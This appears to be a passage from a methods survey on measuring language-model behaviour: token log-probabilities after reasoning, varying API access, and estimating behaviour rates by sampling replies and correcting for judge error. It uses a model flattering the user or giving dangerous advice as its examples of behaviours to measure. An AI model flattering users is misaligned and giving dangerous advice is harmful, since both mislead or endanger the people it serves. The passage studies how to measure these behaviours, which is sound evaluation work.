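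Ahnert and colleagues measured reasoning models' token probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. If the trace has already settled the answer, each measurement is close to a single sampled answer, even though it looks like a full distribution. This is less of a problem for their population results, which average over many simulated people, than for a claim about one prompt. Reading the probabilities or stopping generation too early causes other errors. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues examined, the software stopped generation at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off during its reasoning, before it gave an answer. Fixing this and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

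### Access to log-probabilities

For commercial models, the choice of measure often depends on what the company's API returns. In 2023, for example, OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

In 2026, access to token log-probabilities varies between models, even those from the same company. *DECK* (2026) obtained them from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but could not get them from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues reported that the interfaces they used for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not provide the log-probabilities needed for multiple-choice scoring. Newer models can also offer more access. *MORABLES* (2025) had found no log-probability access for Gemini Flash 2.0, the predecessor of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

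*MORABLES* reports that the 20 tokens for which GPT-4o returns log-probabilities consistently included the answer letters. Such a list can be enough for a multiple-choice question, but not for Kauf and colleagues' method, which needs the probability of every word in a sentence that the experimenter supplies.

### Behaviour without fixed options

Many questions about behaviour have no list of possible answers. A researcher may want to know how often a model flatters the user or gives dangerous advice, for example. The probability of such a behaviour B is the total probability of all the replies that show it:

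P(B|x) = Σ_{y in B} p(y|x)

Ansari could calculate this sum exactly for random numbers with little more computation than sampling, but a paragraph-length answer has far too many possible versions to score. Even short answers can be difficult. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of asking for a noble gas, which has seven correct answers, each of which can be written in different ways. The probability of any one string can therefore be low even if the model almost always answers correctly.

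For longer replies, the usual method is to sample many and have a person or another model judge whether each shows the behaviour. The share judged to show it estimates P(B|x), so the earlier sample-size calculations apply. Comparing the log-probabilities of one flattering reply and one honest reply avoids sampling, but it only measures the preference between those two texts. Tuning could make the model less likely to write that flattering reply but more likely to flatter with different wording.

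Judging adds its own errors. If the judge detects a share s of the replies that show the behaviour and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured rate is

f + (s − f) × P(B|x)

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1% of control replies and 3% of treatment replies, and the judge detects 90% of true cases (s) and wrongly flags 2% of other replies (f). The measured rates are then 2.9% and 4.6%. The difference shrinks only from 2 percentage points to 1.8, but the log-odds effect falls from 1.12 to 0.50 nats. False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare, as it often is after tuning.

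A researcher can estimate s and f by having people label a sample of the replies, and then correct the measured rates. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on their opinion questions. String matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of labelled replies, while a model they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies identified it in 99%. The error rates should be estimated separately for the base and tuned models. A base model may continue with another question or an imagined dialogue, and a judge that works well on chat replies may misread such text. These errors could create an apparent difference between the models or hide a real one.
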